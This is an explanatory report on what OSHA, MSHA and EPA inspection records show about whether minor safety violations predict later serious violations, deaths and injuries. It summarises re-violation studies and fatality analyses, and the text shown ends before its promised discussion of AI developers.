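# Do minor safety and environmental violations predict serious ones? The evidence from inspection records, and what it implies for AI developers

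## What does an inspection record show about a site?

Government inspectors in the United States visit factories, building sites, mines and polluting plants and record each violation they find. Some of these records go back more than fifty years. Researchers use them to study whether sites with many minor violations are more likely than others to have serious violations or fatal accidents later. Regulators want to know too, because they cannot watch every site and must decide where to send inspectors and how severely to punish violations. The same question now comes up for companies that build advanced AI, which have had visible minor safety lapses but not the catastrophes people fear.

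An inspection record is a by-product of enforcement and was not designed to measure danger. What a researcher can learn from it depends a good deal on how often inspectors visit and how they classify what they find.

### Who inspects, and how often

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most private workplaces. Its own inspectors work in 29 states, and state agencies do the job in the other 21 under plans OSHA has approved. OSHA inspected 33,393 of roughly 8 million workplaces in fiscal 2019, or about one in 240, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021). OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives 34,696 federal inspections for fiscal 2024. The law firm Ogletree Deakins, summarising the government's budget for fiscal 2026, reports a projection of 35,663 state inspections. Federal and state inspections together,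 about 70,000 a year, reach less than 1 percent of workplaces.

Congress requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect each underground mine at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice (GovExec, 2025). Over ten years, MSHA therefore inspects an underground mine at least 40 times, while OSHA doesn't inspect a typical workplace at all. Mine operators must also report to MSHA every injury that needs more than first aid.

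The gap is large in West Virginia, which has both coal mines and chemical plants. Two workers died there in 2026 in a chemical reaction at Ames Goldsmith Catalyst Refiners, near Charleston. OSHA had cited the plant in 2018 and had not returned since, according to WTOP News' *OSHA has 6 inspectors to keep 60,000 West Virginia workplaces safe* (2026). Anyone who looked up the plant in 2025 would have found one old inspection and could not have told whether seven years without a citation reflected good conduct or a lack of inspections.

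The Labor Department's inspector general found that MSHA left nearly 1,600 mandatory inspections incomplete in fiscal 2018–2021 while reporting a completion rate of nearly 100 percent, according to the National Law Review. Almost 13,000 mines were due at least two visits a year, so the incomplete inspections were probably under 2 percent of the total. This reflects badly on the agency's bookkeeping, but its mine data are still far denser than anything OSHA holds.

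The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces pollution law with the states, which do most of the inspections. How often a plant is inspected depends on the law and on the plant's size. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA's policy calls for a full evaluation of most large emitters every two years. Plants also supply part of the pollution record themselves. A factory with a permit to discharge into a river samples its own wastewater and files the results, and a reading over the limit counts as a violation even if no inspector was there. Because EPA relies on the states for most inspections, its oversight of them matters, and its inspector general named that oversight one of the agency's six most serious management challenges for fiscal 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements* (2026).

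OSHA's coverage is shrinking. The agency lost more than 180 inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025, as its head acknowledged in a reply to senators described in *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, a bulletin from the law firm Jones Walker. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, counts 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports that federal OSHA would need 191 years at that strength to visit each workplace once, up from 84 years in 1991. The administration planned 24,929 federal inspections for fiscal 2026 and proposes 22,040 for fiscal 2027, according to the trade magazine ISHN, which puts the 2027 figure at 36 percent below 2024.

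Mine inspections look more secure. MSHA has asked for 1,590 full-time posts in fiscal 2027, down from 1,635, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins expects regular mine inspections to continue. But the AFL-CIO, quoted in Common Dreams, says MSHA already has too few inspectors to inspect mines as often as the law requires.

### What the agencies call minor and serious

OSHA inspectors put each violation into a legal class. The lowest class, *other than serious*, covers violations that relate to safety or health but would probably not kill or seriously injure anyone. An unsigned injury log is a typical example. A *serious* violation involves a hazard that is likely to cause death or serious harm and that the employer knew or should have known about. A *willful* violation is one the employer commits knowingly or with plain indifference to the law.

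A recent case in Texas involved both higher classes of violation. In January 2026 a mini-excavator fatally trapped a worker against a concrete beam in the crawl space under an elementary school. The U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor cites Texas contractor, staffing company* (2026) reports that OSHA cited the contractor for one willful violation because it had removed the rollover protection from its excavators so that they would fit into the space. OSHA also cited it for 15 serious violations, including failing to test the air and to train employees for work in confined spaces.

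Two other labels describe a site's history. If OSHA cites a factory for an unguarded press and finds the same standard violated there again within a set period (three years until 2008, five afterwards), it can label the new violation a *repeat*. If the factory never fitted the guard, the label is *failure to abate*, which brings additional penalties. Two veteran OSHA administrators told Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, that inspectors may prefer the repeat label because a failure-to-abate case requires proof that the employer never corrected the hazard.

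*The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2021) has the best data on how often inspectors use each class. It covers all 212,397 federal OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2012 in the 29 states where OSHA does its own inspecting. The inspections averaged between four and five violations each.

| Class of violation | Number | Share |
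|---|---|---|
| Serious | 661,745 | 70.2% |
| Other than serious | 257,202 | 27.3% |
| Repeat | 14,020 | 1.5% |
| Willful | 5,618 | 0.6% |
| Unclassified | 3,608 | 0.4% |
| Total | 942,193 | 100% |

Seven in ten violations in OSHA's files are classified as "serious". The label is this common because it legally depends on how bad the injury would be if an accident happened, regardless of how likely the accident is. A missing guard on a machine that somebody uses twice a year can qualify, because a hand caught in the machine would be gravely injured.

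Violations in this class also vary widely in how dangerous they are. Mendeloff and colleagues chose 91 often-cited standards and asked three recently retired senior OSHA officials how frequently an uncorrected violation of each would injure someone within a year. The violations in their sample, all of them serious, willful or repeat, averaged about 6 on a scale from 3 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Fines also varied widely. About a fifth of the initial violations drew an individual penalty of roughly $50 or less, partly because OSHA can combine several related violations into a single fine.

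MSHA's dividing line is somewhat stricter because it takes into account how likely an accident is. Its inspectors mark a violation as *significant and substantial* if it is reasonably likely to result in a serious injury or illness, according to Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor finds no mining operations have significant reoccurring violations*. Coal dust piled up beside a hot conveyor roller would normally qualify, unlike a gap in the mine's examination book. EPA's main dividing line under the Clean Air Act is whether a plant is a *high priority violator*, meaning that its violations are grave or persistent. These plants face closer scrutiny and higher fines. A plant that builds a large new source of emissions without the required permit falls into this category, but one that files a report a few days late usually does not.

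So a finding about "serious violations" in one of these systems does not apply directly to another. If researchers use OSHA's legal classes to test whether minor violations predict serious ones, they are testing whether about a quarter of all violations predict most of the rest. A positive result would tell us little about disasters. Willful and repeat violations are closer to what most people mean by serious misconduct, but together they make up only about 2 percent of the total.

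### Why the reason for a visit matters

Inspectors visit sites for different reasons, and the reason affects what they find. In the manufacturing data, 49 percent of inspections were *programmed*, meaning that OSHA chose the site under its own plan. Another 31 percent followed a complaint, usually from a worker. Referrals from other inspectors or agencies accounted for 9 percent, follow-ups on earlier citations for 4 percent, and accident investigations, nearly all of them after a death, for 2 percent. The programmed share was similar across all industries, at 45 percent of OSHA's inspections in fiscal 2019, according to GAO.

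Programmed inspections give the most comparable evidence, mainly because more of them are comprehensive. Mendeloff and colleagues report that 71 percent were, against 10 percent of complaint inspections and 6 percent of follow-ups. An inspector who comes about a complaint looks at the hazard in the complaint, so the absence of other violations in the report is weak evidence about the rest of the plant. OSHA also picks sites for programmed visits largely at random, but only from groups it considers dangerous, such as industries with high injury rates, so the results describe the riskier part of the economy.

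Accident investigations pose the opposite problem. After a death, inspectors go over the site closely and usually find violations, as they did under the school in Texas. If a researcher includes those citations in the site's record, they will seem to predict the death, even though the death led to them. A test of prediction should therefore count only violations cited before the accident.

An inspection record also depends on the inspector's training. Industrial hygienists carry out health inspections and mostly cite violations of health standards, such as limits on dust. Safety specialists carry out safety inspections and look for hazards such as unguarded machines. A plant that was cited for dust and later passes a safety inspection may therefore still have too much dust.

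### What never reaches the record

Except where polluters report their own readings, a violation enters the record only if someone inspects the site, notices the problem and decides to cite it, which leaves many violations unrecorded.

In an earlier study, Mendeloff (1984) took accidents that involved a violation and asked a panel of inspectors how likely a visit the day before would have been to catch it. The panel put the chance above 80 percent for missing machine guards, but between 20 and 50 percent for most other standards. These estimates are judgements that nobody tested in the field, but they imply that inspectors overlook more than half of many kinds of violation. One constraint is time, since the median programmed safety inspection lasts 3 hours at a plant with fewer than 10 employees and only 7.5 hours at one with 100 to 249.

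The violations inspectors find depend partly on what they expect. They read a site's file before they visit, so they know which standards it broke last time and may check those first. They also return to some sites more often than others. According to Mendeloff and colleagues, David Weil found in 1996 that OSHA was more likely to reinspect custom woodworking shops that had more violations at the first visit. A site may therefore have a long record because conditions there are bad or because inspectors have visited it many times, and researchers can't tell which unless they account for the number of visits.

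Changes in the law also affect how many violations inspectors record. In April 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA could cite an employer for failing to record an injury only within six months of the failure. OSHA had been citing failures up to about five and a half years old. GAO counted 454 inspections that found five or more recordkeeping violations in the seven and a half years before the ruling, and 29 in the seven and a half years after it. The drop reflects the ruling rather than better recordkeeping. Changes in enforcement may be affecting recent figures in a similar way. The senators whose letter Jones Walker describes cite OSHA statistics in which inspections fell by 20 percent between April to September 2024 and the same months of 2025, while findings of willful violations fell by 42 percent. That is over a quarter fewer willful findings per inspection. A shortage of experienced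 inspectors, or a new attitude among the agency's leaders, seems a likelier explanation than employers reforming that quickly, although the figures alone are not enough to tell.

Injury records have a separate weakness because employers write them. OSHA requires employers to report a death within 8 hours and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Employers record lesser injuries that need more than first aid in a workplace log, but firms with ten or fewer employees and some whole industries don't have to keep one. Certain employers must also send OSHA a yearly summary of the log. GAO compared the summaries OSHA received with the number of workplaces that should have sent one, which it estimated from census data. It found summaries for 35 percent of those workplaces for 2016, 42 percent for 2017 and 46 percent for 2018. The gap is large, although GAO warns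 that its estimate cannot establish who broke the law because the census categories do not match the rule exactly.

OSHA did little about employers who failed to report. In 2019 it identified nearly 220,000 employers who might have failed to report, and it mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. From mid-December 2017 to September 2019 it cited 255 employers for not reporting.

A filed summary can also be wrong. The AFL-CIO estimates the true number of injuries and illnesses in private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. The official count for 2018 was about 3.5 million. The size of the gap is uncertain because the AFL-CIO campaigns for stricter enforcement and the two figures may not cover the same year.

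### Three different predictions

People who say that small problems predict big ones may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Inspection records tend to make minor violations look like better predictors of serious ones than they are, because inspectors record both. A thorough inspector cites more of each, so a site with thorough inspectors will show many minor and many serious violations whatever its real condition. Enforcement has the opposite effect. A citation obliges the employer to fix the hazard, and if the threat of a higher fine works, a site cited last year may be safer this year because of the citation.

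A different claim is that violations predict injuries or deaths. This is closer to what the public cares about, and these outcomes don't depend on what an inspector notices. Deaths are also much harder to hide than minor injuries, but they are rare. OSHA reports 5,283 fatal work injuries for 2023, fewer than one for every 1,500 workplaces, so a study needs either a very large sample or sites that inspectors visit constantly. This is largely why mines are so useful to researchers.

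The remaining claim is that minor injuries or near misses predict deaths. These can happen without a violation, since a worker can slip on a floor that meets every standard. Testing this claim depends on employers recording such events honestly. A careful firm that logs every cut will look worse on paper than a careless one that logs almost none. If the deaths happen at the careless firm, under-reporting could hide a real link or even make it appear reversed.

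## Do workplaces that have been cited break the rules again?

If a site's record predicts anything, it should at least predict repeats of the same violation. A plant that OSHA has cited for an unguarded press, for example, should be more likely than other plants to have one a few years later. Most of the research on this covers manufacturing, and its results seem at first to conflict. Researchers who track individual rules find that plants break some of them again quite often, but those who count all violations find far fewer at a plant's second inspection than at its first.

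### One rule at a time

Mendeloff and colleagues started with 23,499 inspections of manufacturing plants in 1992–2002 in which OSHA cited a serious, repeat or willful violation of at least one of 91 common standards. They then checked every programmed, complaint and follow-up inspection of the same plants over the next ten years. They counted a *re-violation* whenever OSHA cited the same standard again as a serious, repeat or willful violation. A plant that was first cited under three standards and then inspected twice more gave them six chances to observe a re-violation. They observed one in 6.9 percent of the 181,040 chances.

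That figure understates how often plants repeat a violation, because many of the later inspections were too narrow, or of the wrong kind, to detect it. Mendeloff and colleagues therefore calculated a separate rate for each standard and progressively narrowed the set of inspections they counted. The median standard had a re-violation rate of 4.0 percent across all later inspections. The median rose to 7.6 percent when they counted only programmed inspections of the right kind (safety inspections for safety standards, health inspections for health standards).

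| Type of later inspection | Mean rate across standards | Median rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed, safety | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Programmed, health | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| Complaint, safety | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| Complaint, health | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Follow-up, safety | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Follow-up, health | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The differences between standards are much larger than the differences between types of inspection. In programmed inspections of the right kind, about a third of the 91 standards had re-violation rates above 10 percent. Some of the highest are below, along with a few more ordinary ones. (The *point of operation* is the part of a machine that cuts or presses, and *lockout* means keeping a machine switched off while somebody repairs it.)

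| Standard | Re-violation rate | Later inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Machine guarding, general rule | 35.9% | 3,412 |
| Exposure limits for dusts | 30.9% | 194 |
| Engineering controls for toxic substances | 29.9% | 288 |
| Guarding the point of operation, all machines | 24.1% | 2,318 |
| Guarding the point of operation, power presses | 22.9% | 746 |
| Periodic inspection of lockout procedures | 21.3% | 917 |
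| Railings on platforms over four feet high | 18.8% | 1,471 |
| Written plan for communicating chemical hazards | 13.4% | 704 |
| Clean and dry floors | 11.8% | 246 |

The highest few rates probably overstate how often workplaces repeat the same violation. Inspectors often cite the general machine guarding rule alongside a more specific one, so a plant with a bad guard on a saw in 1995 and a bad guard on a punch press in 2001 counts as breaking the same rule twice. Each toxic exposure standard covers many substances, so the second citation may be for a different chemical. The rate for the power press rule is much less affected, because that rule covers one kind of machine and one kind of injury. Inspectors found it broken again in more than a fifth of later programmed safety inspections.

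A more basic limitation is that the study follows only plants that OSHA had already cited. It doesn't report how often inspectors find, say, an unguarded press at similar plants that had never been cited for one. If that rate were also 23 percent, an earlier citation would not help predict another violation. That seems unlikely, but the re-violation rates alone cannot rule it out.

Annual re-violation rates rose somewhat, mostly in health inspections, in the first few years after the original citation, then stayed fairly level for the rest of the decade.

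### Why OSHA's own repeat labels are so rare

Repeated and uncorrected violations look rarer when measured by OSHA's official labels. In the manufacturing data, OSHA labeled 1.5 percent of violations as repeat and only 3,636, about one in 250, as failures to abate.

Much of the gap arises because the official share includes violations at plants that OSHA was visiting for the first time, where a repeat is impossible, while the re-violation rate covers only plants that already have a citation. The time limit on the repeat label, three years for most of the period, also contributes. Since re-violation rates barely changed over ten years, many re-violations must have come too late to qualify.

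The rest comes from how inspectors choose labels. Failure to abate is harder to prove than a repeat, and the figures for follow-up inspections suggest that inspectors cite a repeat instead. Follow-ups were 4 percent of all inspections but produced 30 percent of all repeat citations. Inspectors cited only 66 failures to abate on these visits in 21 years. Presumably, at least some of the repeats were hazards that nobody had fixed.

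About 15 percent of follow-up inspections led to a repeat citation, compared with 2 percent of programmed inspections and 3 percent of complaint inspections. Employers have to tell OSHA when they have corrected a violation, and those who don't are the most likely to get a follow-up inspection, so the 15 percent rate doesn't apply to cited employers as a whole.

So most employers do seem to fix what OSHA cites, at least for a while. But a plant's count of official repeat violations leaves out many of the times it broke the same rule again.

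### Why the more dangerous rules are broken again more often

Mendeloff and colleagues found that employers did not take the most care over hazards that often injure people, or over rules they had already been fined heavily for breaking. Economists would usually expect both, because they assume that employers weigh the cost of obeying a rule against the cost of breaking it. The study used a statistical model that controlled for the plant's size and industry, the presence of a union, the type of inspection and the year.

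Each extra point on the retired officials' hazard scale, which runs from 3 to 9, was associated with a 9 to 15 percent higher re-violation rate in every kind of inspection except health follow-ups. In programmed safety inspections, where the average rate was 11.75 percent, that meant an increase of 1.7 percentage points. Larger fines were also followed by more repeat violations, the opposite of their intended effect. In programmed and complaint safety inspections, plants whose original fines for breaking a standard were above the lowest fifth were 20 to 30 percent more likely to break it again. Programmed and complaint health inspections showed no such relationship.

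The paper suggests that inspectors may be looking harder for these violations. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* requires inspectors to read a plant's file. An inspector who has a few hours in a plant and has read that it once paid a large fine over an unguarded press will probably check the press. If she checks the floor for spills only when time allows, press violations will have a higher re-violation rate than spills, even if the plant neglects both equally.

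Other results in the study fit this account. Machine guarding violations, which inspectors find easiest to spot, have some of the highest re-violation rates. Unionised plants had 14 percent more re-violations than other plants in programmed safety inspections but 25 percent fewer in complaint inspections. Workers at union plants often walk round with the inspector, and Huber found in 2007 that this leads to more citations in programmed inspections. Their presence makes less difference in complaint inspections, where the inspector already knows what to look for. If the number of re-violations simply measured how careless the employer is, it would be hard to explain why union plants had more in one type of inspection and fewer in the other.

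Another possible explanation is that plants with large fines were already more likely to break the rules again. OSHA bases a fine on the gravity of the hazard and then reduces it for small firms, good faith and a clean history, so a large fine could reflect a worse problem or less cooperative managers. The researchers could adjust for size but not for good faith or history.

If bad management were the main reason, though, large fines for a plant's other violations should also predict a repeat violation, and Mendeloff and colleagues expected that they would. They found no such link in programmed safety inspections. In three other types of inspection, plants whose other fines totaled more than roughly $20,000 were less likely to break the original standard again than plants with the smallest totals: 24 percent less likely in safety complaint inspections, 45 percent in programmed health inspections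 and 80 percent in health complaint inspections. Perhaps fines that large get senior managers' attention.

One finding does seem to reflect employers' own behaviour. The longer OSHA gave a plant to fix a violation, the more likely the plant was to relapse, and doubling the deadline raised the rate by 5 to 10 percent. OSHA allows more time for difficult or expensive repairs, so plants seem more likely to relapse when the original problem was hard to fix. But the model as a whole explains little of the difference between plants that relapse and plants that don't (its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.056).

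### The second inspection finds much less

Older studies count all the violations an inspector finds and compare a plant's first inspection with its later ones. *Longitudinal Patterns of Compliance with Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (Gray and Jones, 1991) covers manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1983, OSHA's first twelve years. First inspections produced 6.3 citations on average, and the paper estimates that inspections reduced that number by 3.1 to 3.5, or about half.

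The result has held up, although a fall of one half is towards the top of the range. *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) analysed 549,398 inspections from 1972 to 2006, controlling for inspection type, industry, plant size and year. Violations fell by 28 to 48 percent from the first inspection to the second and much more slowly after that, and the pattern was the same in each of the four periods studied. OSHA found more violations when more time had passed since its last inspection, but the increase was only about 15 percent over five years.

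Evidence on air quality makes it less likely that citations fall simply because inspectors are less thorough the second time. *Are OSHA Health Inspections Effective?* (Gray and Jones, 1990) examined both citations and measurements of workers' exposure to regulated substances. Citations and readings above the legal limit both fell with repeated inspections, and the first inspection had the largest effect. Inspectors still decide what to sample, but they have less room for judgement when taking a reading than when issuing a citation.

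Fear of fines probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. Gray and Jones report that the average fine for a serious violation was $276 in 1977–80 and $192 in 1981–84. They suggest that a first inspection may also teach a firm the rules and shock its managers into acting. One visit can correct ignorance of a rule, which would explain why later visits achieve so much less.

Some of the measured drop may be due to chance. OSHA tends to go back to plants where it found many violations, and a plant that had an unusually bad day at its first inspection would look better at its second even if nobody had fixed anything. The drop is large and consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true effect of an inspection could be a drop of less than half.

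David Weil's work suggests that the effect of inspections depends on the kind of workplace. *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?* (1996) used data from custom woodworking shops and concluded that OSHA had a large effect on compliance despite its limited resources. As in the other studies, violations dropped most after the first inspection and then levelled off. *Assessing OSHA Performance* found that inspections had only a modest effect on large construction firms, even though those firms faced a high chance of inspection every year.

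Construction work itself probably explains part of the difference. Weil (2004) points out in *Making OSHA Inspections More Effective* that the hazards on a construction site change from one phase to the next, as do the crews and the subcontractors who manage them. A guard bolted to a workshop saw may still be there in five years, whereas a guardrail on a half-built floor is gone when the project ends. Last year's citation may therefore be a weaker guide to conditions on a builder's present site than to conditions in a factory. Big contractors also complied better than the rest of the industry to begin with, so they had less to improve.

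### How plants can improve and still relapse

The two lines of research are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Suppose one plant has twelve violations at its first inspection, another has two, and each fixes half of them. The average number of violations falls by half, as Gray and Jones found, but the first plant still has six times as many as the second. A large average improvement therefore doesn't show whether the plants' ranking has changed.

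Most of the violations inspectors find on a return visit also seem to be different from those they cited before. The initial inspections in the study by Mendeloff and colleagues cited an average of 3.6 of the 91 standards. If each has a 6.9 percent chance of being cited again at a later inspection, roughly one old violation recurs for every four later inspections. OSHA's inspections of manufacturing plants averaged between four and five violations each. The comparison is crude because it leaves out less common standards and all minor violations, but the gap is so large that even a sizable error wouldn't change the conclusion. Employers mostly fix what the inspector cited, and the next inspection finds other violations, which may be new or may have been there all along.

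Gray and Jones considered whether one violation might make the next more likely, or whether some plants are just worse than others for lasting reasons such as old equipment or indifferent managers. They thought the first explanation highly unlikely for health violations, because so much time passes between health inspections. It is more plausible that plants differ to begin with and that each improves somewhat after an inspection.

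### Fixing the cited rule and breaking others

*Safety regulation enforcement and production safety* (Fan, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern for whole companies. The study followed 2,965 listed US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. OSHA's database held 4,474 violations by 694 of these firms. For each year, the researchers compared a firm's total past violations with its new violations per 10,000 employees. They separated OSHA's official repeat violations, which involve the same clause, from violations of other clauses.

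After adjusting for firm size, finances, industry and the number of inspections that year, they found that each additional past violation was associated with 0.0024 fewer repeat violations per 10,000 employees, which they put at 7 percent of the average. But it was also associated with 0.029 more violations of other clauses, or about 3 percent of the average. Because repeats are so rare, firms with more past violations had slightly more new ones overall. The increase was larger for recent violations. Each violation in the previous year was associated with 0.46 more violations of other clauses, compared with an average of 1.1.

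Fan and colleagues read this as evidence that firms make narrow fixes. A company cited for having no procedure for storing chemicals will write the procedure but won't necessarily train anyone to follow it. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) discuss a more hopeful view, that a bad inspection surprises managers into paying more attention to safety generally, including hazards that no OSHA standard covers.

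The positive half of the result can be explained without assuming that firms make narrow repairs, however. Firms with poor safety would have many violations in both the past and the future whether or not citations changed anything. Fan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of past violations by using earlier values of the variables, and the signs of their results stayed the same. But it is hard to rule out with such data that some firms are simply worse. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants to know which firms to worry about.

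Before any adjustment, the correlation between a firm's past violations and its later violation rate was only 0.027, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This probably understates the link, because large firms collect many violations by having many plants, while the later rate is divided by their number of employees. Even so, a raw count of a company's past violations is close to useless for ranking companies by their future violations per worker. The finding that past violations are associated with fewer repeats is also fragile, since that correlation was slightly positive before the adjustments.

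The relationship was weaker among firms that had paid higher average fines. Fan and colleagues estimate that past violations would be associated with fewer new ones if the average fine exceeded $10,828, but this is a long extrapolation from their sample's average of about $1,700. Past violations were already associated with fewer new ones among firms certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary workplace safety management standard that requires periodic outside audits. Firms choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may be ones that would have learned from their violations anyway.

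### From minor violations to serious ones

None of these studies tests whether minor violations lead to serious ones. Mendeloff and colleagues excluded other-than-serious violations both at the start and in the follow-up. They note that this makes their re-violation rates somewhat too low, but it also means that a plant with ten minor violations and no serious ones never entered the sample. The studies of inspection sequence report totals that combine the classes. Fan and colleagues also counted all classes equally when totaling a firm's violations.

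Two limited findings bear indirectly on the question. Once OSHA has cited them, employers don't seem to neglect minor violations more than serious ones. Of the 3,636 failures to abate in the manufacturing data, 787 (22 percent) were in the other-than-serious class, which made up 27 percent of all violations. Fan and colleagues also found that firms with a larger share of willful and repeat violations in their past had somewhat more violations later, though the result was only weakly significant. This suggests that the gravity of past violations, as well as their number, may help predict later ones. It doesn't show how well a history of only minor violations predicts them.

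A researcher could test this directly with OSHA's records by taking plants that had only minor violations at a comprehensive inspection, matching them with plants of the same size and industry that had no violations, and comparing what inspectors found at the next comprehensive inspection. Willful violations would be the most interesting outcome, but they are so rare that a study would need a very large sample.

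The researcher would also have to avoid treating every repeat violation as serious, since Gray and Jones point out that some are other than serious. If a plant fails to sign its injury log two years in a row, OSHA can record the second failure as a repeat violation, which sounds more serious and usually carries a larger fine. A study that counted the second failure as serious would find that minor violations escalate, when the plant had only repeated a minor one.

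## Do citations predict deaths and serious injuries?

Deaths and injuries are a better test of an inspection record than later citations, because they don't depend on what an inspector notices. But there is less evidence about them, and the findings conflict across industries and workplace sizes.

### How many deaths involve a violation

Mendeloff's 1984 study, which supplied the estimates above of what inspectors overlook, examined 645 work deaths in California in 1976. Violations contributed to 13 to 19 percent of them, or roughly 84 to 123. Safety engineers judged that an inspector visiting the day before could have detected about half of those violations. So if inspectors had visited every one of these workplaces the day before the accident, they would have had a chance to prevent perhaps 40 to 60 of the 645 deaths.

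As noted earlier, inspectors are much more likely to catch a missing machine guard than most other violations. A likely reason is that a missing guard stays missing, while many other hazards are brief. If a roofer works without a harness for ten minutes in the afternoon, an inspector who came that morning won't see it.

Later figures look much higher. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), from the research institute RAND, covers 17,481 deaths that federal and state OSHA inspectors investigated from 1992 to 2001. Inspectors cited a serious violation in nearly 70 percent of cases in construction and manufacturing, about half in services, and just over 40 percent in retail and finance. The share also varied by type of accident.

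| Type of fatal accident | Share with a serious violation |
|---|---|
| Electric shock | 70.1% |
| Fall from a height | 68.8% |
| Caught in or between objects | 65.5% |
| Struck by an object | 58.2% |
| Heart or breathing failure | 36.2% |

These figures are closer to Mendeloff's than they look, because OSHA doesn't investigate most work deaths. It leaves out most traffic deaths and homicides, and it has no authority over mines or the self-employed. In the mid-2000s it investigated roughly a third of all fatal work injuries. If about 60 percent of those involved a serious violation, then violations played a part in about 20 percent of all fatal work injuries, just above the top of Mendeloff's range.

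Even 20 percent probably overstates how many deaths the violations caused. RAND points out that inspectors cite violations that contributed to a death, but these may only have made the accident slightly more likely or the injury slightly worse. Inspectors also found about three serious violations per inspection in the manufacturing data described earlier, and nearly all of those inspections had nothing to do with an accident. Finding a serious violation after a death is therefore weaker evidence that it caused the death than it may seem, although after a fatal accident inspectors mostly cite violations they believe are related to it.

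Some fatal hazards don't violate any rule. *How Can Workplace Injuries Be Prevented?* (1979) found that OSHA had no standard for some of the hazards that were killing workers, because it wasn't using the results of its accident investigations to direct its work. OSHA and the states were then investigating over 5,000 serious accidents a year. OSHA has since issued more standards, but a fatal accident can still happen at a plant that complies with all of them.

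### Citations as a sign of bad management

A violation can help predict a death without causing it. A manager who lets machine guards go missing may also skimp on training, and an untrained worker may later die in an accident unrelated to the guards. If managers like this are common, citations could predict many more deaths than the cited violations directly cause.

McWane, an Alabama manufacturer of cast iron pipe, seems to have had both many violations and a high death rate. According to the Boston Fed's *Accidents Will Happen* (2003), the company had 5,000 employees and more than 4,600 documented injuries between 1995 and early 2003, including nine deaths. OSHA had cited it for over 400 violations. If its workforce was about the same size throughout, it had roughly 22 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. RAND's figures for iron foundries in 1992–2001 range from about 4 to 18, depending on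 the size of the plant. But McWane became known through a nine-month investigation by three news organisations, and journalists rarely investigate a foundry for that long if it has many violations but no deaths. We therefore can't tell from this case how many such foundries exist.

Enforcement can hide a link between citations and danger by making the cited plants safer. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* used data on 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and estimated that injuries fell by 22 percent in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had no apparent effect. Suppose penalised plants start with an injury rate 28 percent above that of other plants. A 22 percent fall would bring them level with the rest (1.28 × 0.78 ≈ 1). A researcher who looked only at the later years would find no link between penalties and injuries,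 even though the penalised plants had been more dangerous when OSHA inspected them.

Violations may also be too common to distinguish one workplace from another. Researchers who evaluated 40 small metal-fabrication businesses for a trial of safety training found that over 40 percent of the devices needed for machine guarding were missing or inadequate, and that 35 percent of the required safety programs didn't exist. An inspector could probably have cited nearly any of these shops, so a citation at one of them would mostly show that an inspector had been there.

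### Deaths at construction and manufacturing firms

Companies that hire contractors often screen bidders by their OSHA violations, whether a worker has died recently, and their rate of injuries that cause missed workdays. Researchers tested these measures as predictors in eleven analyses, some using national data and some using Pennsylvania data, and adjusted for industry, employment and trends over time. The results for fatal or catastrophic accidents are below.

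| Firm's past record | Later fatal accidents in construction | Later fatal accidents in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations | Probably more | No clear effect |
| A recent death | Apparently fewer | Probably fewer |
| Rate of lost-workday injuries | No effect | No clear effect |

The result for construction is the most direct evidence that violations predict later deaths, but it is tentative. The researchers said violations "probably" predict more deaths. They considered this evidence less certain than their finding about past deaths, but good enough to support using violations to screen contractors. They didn't estimate how much riskier a firm with many serious violations is, which is what a company choosing between two bidders would most want to know. Because they tested serious violations, the result doesn't show whether a builder with many minor ones is more dangerous.

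Violations seem to be better predictors in construction than in manufacturing, which is surprising because hazards on a construction site change quickly. One possible explanation is that a firm's record reflects how it is run, and the firm takes its habits to the next site. Another is that a modest effect is easier to detect when there are more deaths, and RAND counted 6,739 investigated deaths in construction in 1992–2001, compared with 3,903 in manufacturing. If that is the reason, the link may exist in manufacturing too but be too weak for these analyses to find.

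Firms in both industries seemed less likely to have another fatal accident in the two years after one. The researchers suggest that a death may renew a firm's attention to safety, and they advise companies not to hold a recent one against a contractor. Builders may also lose contracts after a death and have fewer workers at risk, which could explain the result if the employment figures were too old to show the change. In either case, a firm's record can mislead if the firm changes in response to what is on it.

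Past injury rates did predict later injury rates fairly well, at least for firms with more than 50 employees and over periods of up to three years. The next section discusses the separate question of whether minor injuries predict deaths.

### Injuries at 9,004 factories

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can detect smaller effects by studying injuries. The most recent analysis appeared in July 2026 and covered 9,004 US manufacturing plants from 2016 to 2020. It matched the injury figures that employers send to OSHA with the agency's inspection records to examine how a plant's inspections and violations in one year related to its accident rate afterwards.

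An isolated violation had no significant association with later accidents. Plants where inspectors found violations repeatedly, over several years, had higher accident rates. The researchers take this to mean that unsafe practices had become routine at those plants. (They counted any violations that recurred over the years, which is much broader than OSHA's official repeat class.)

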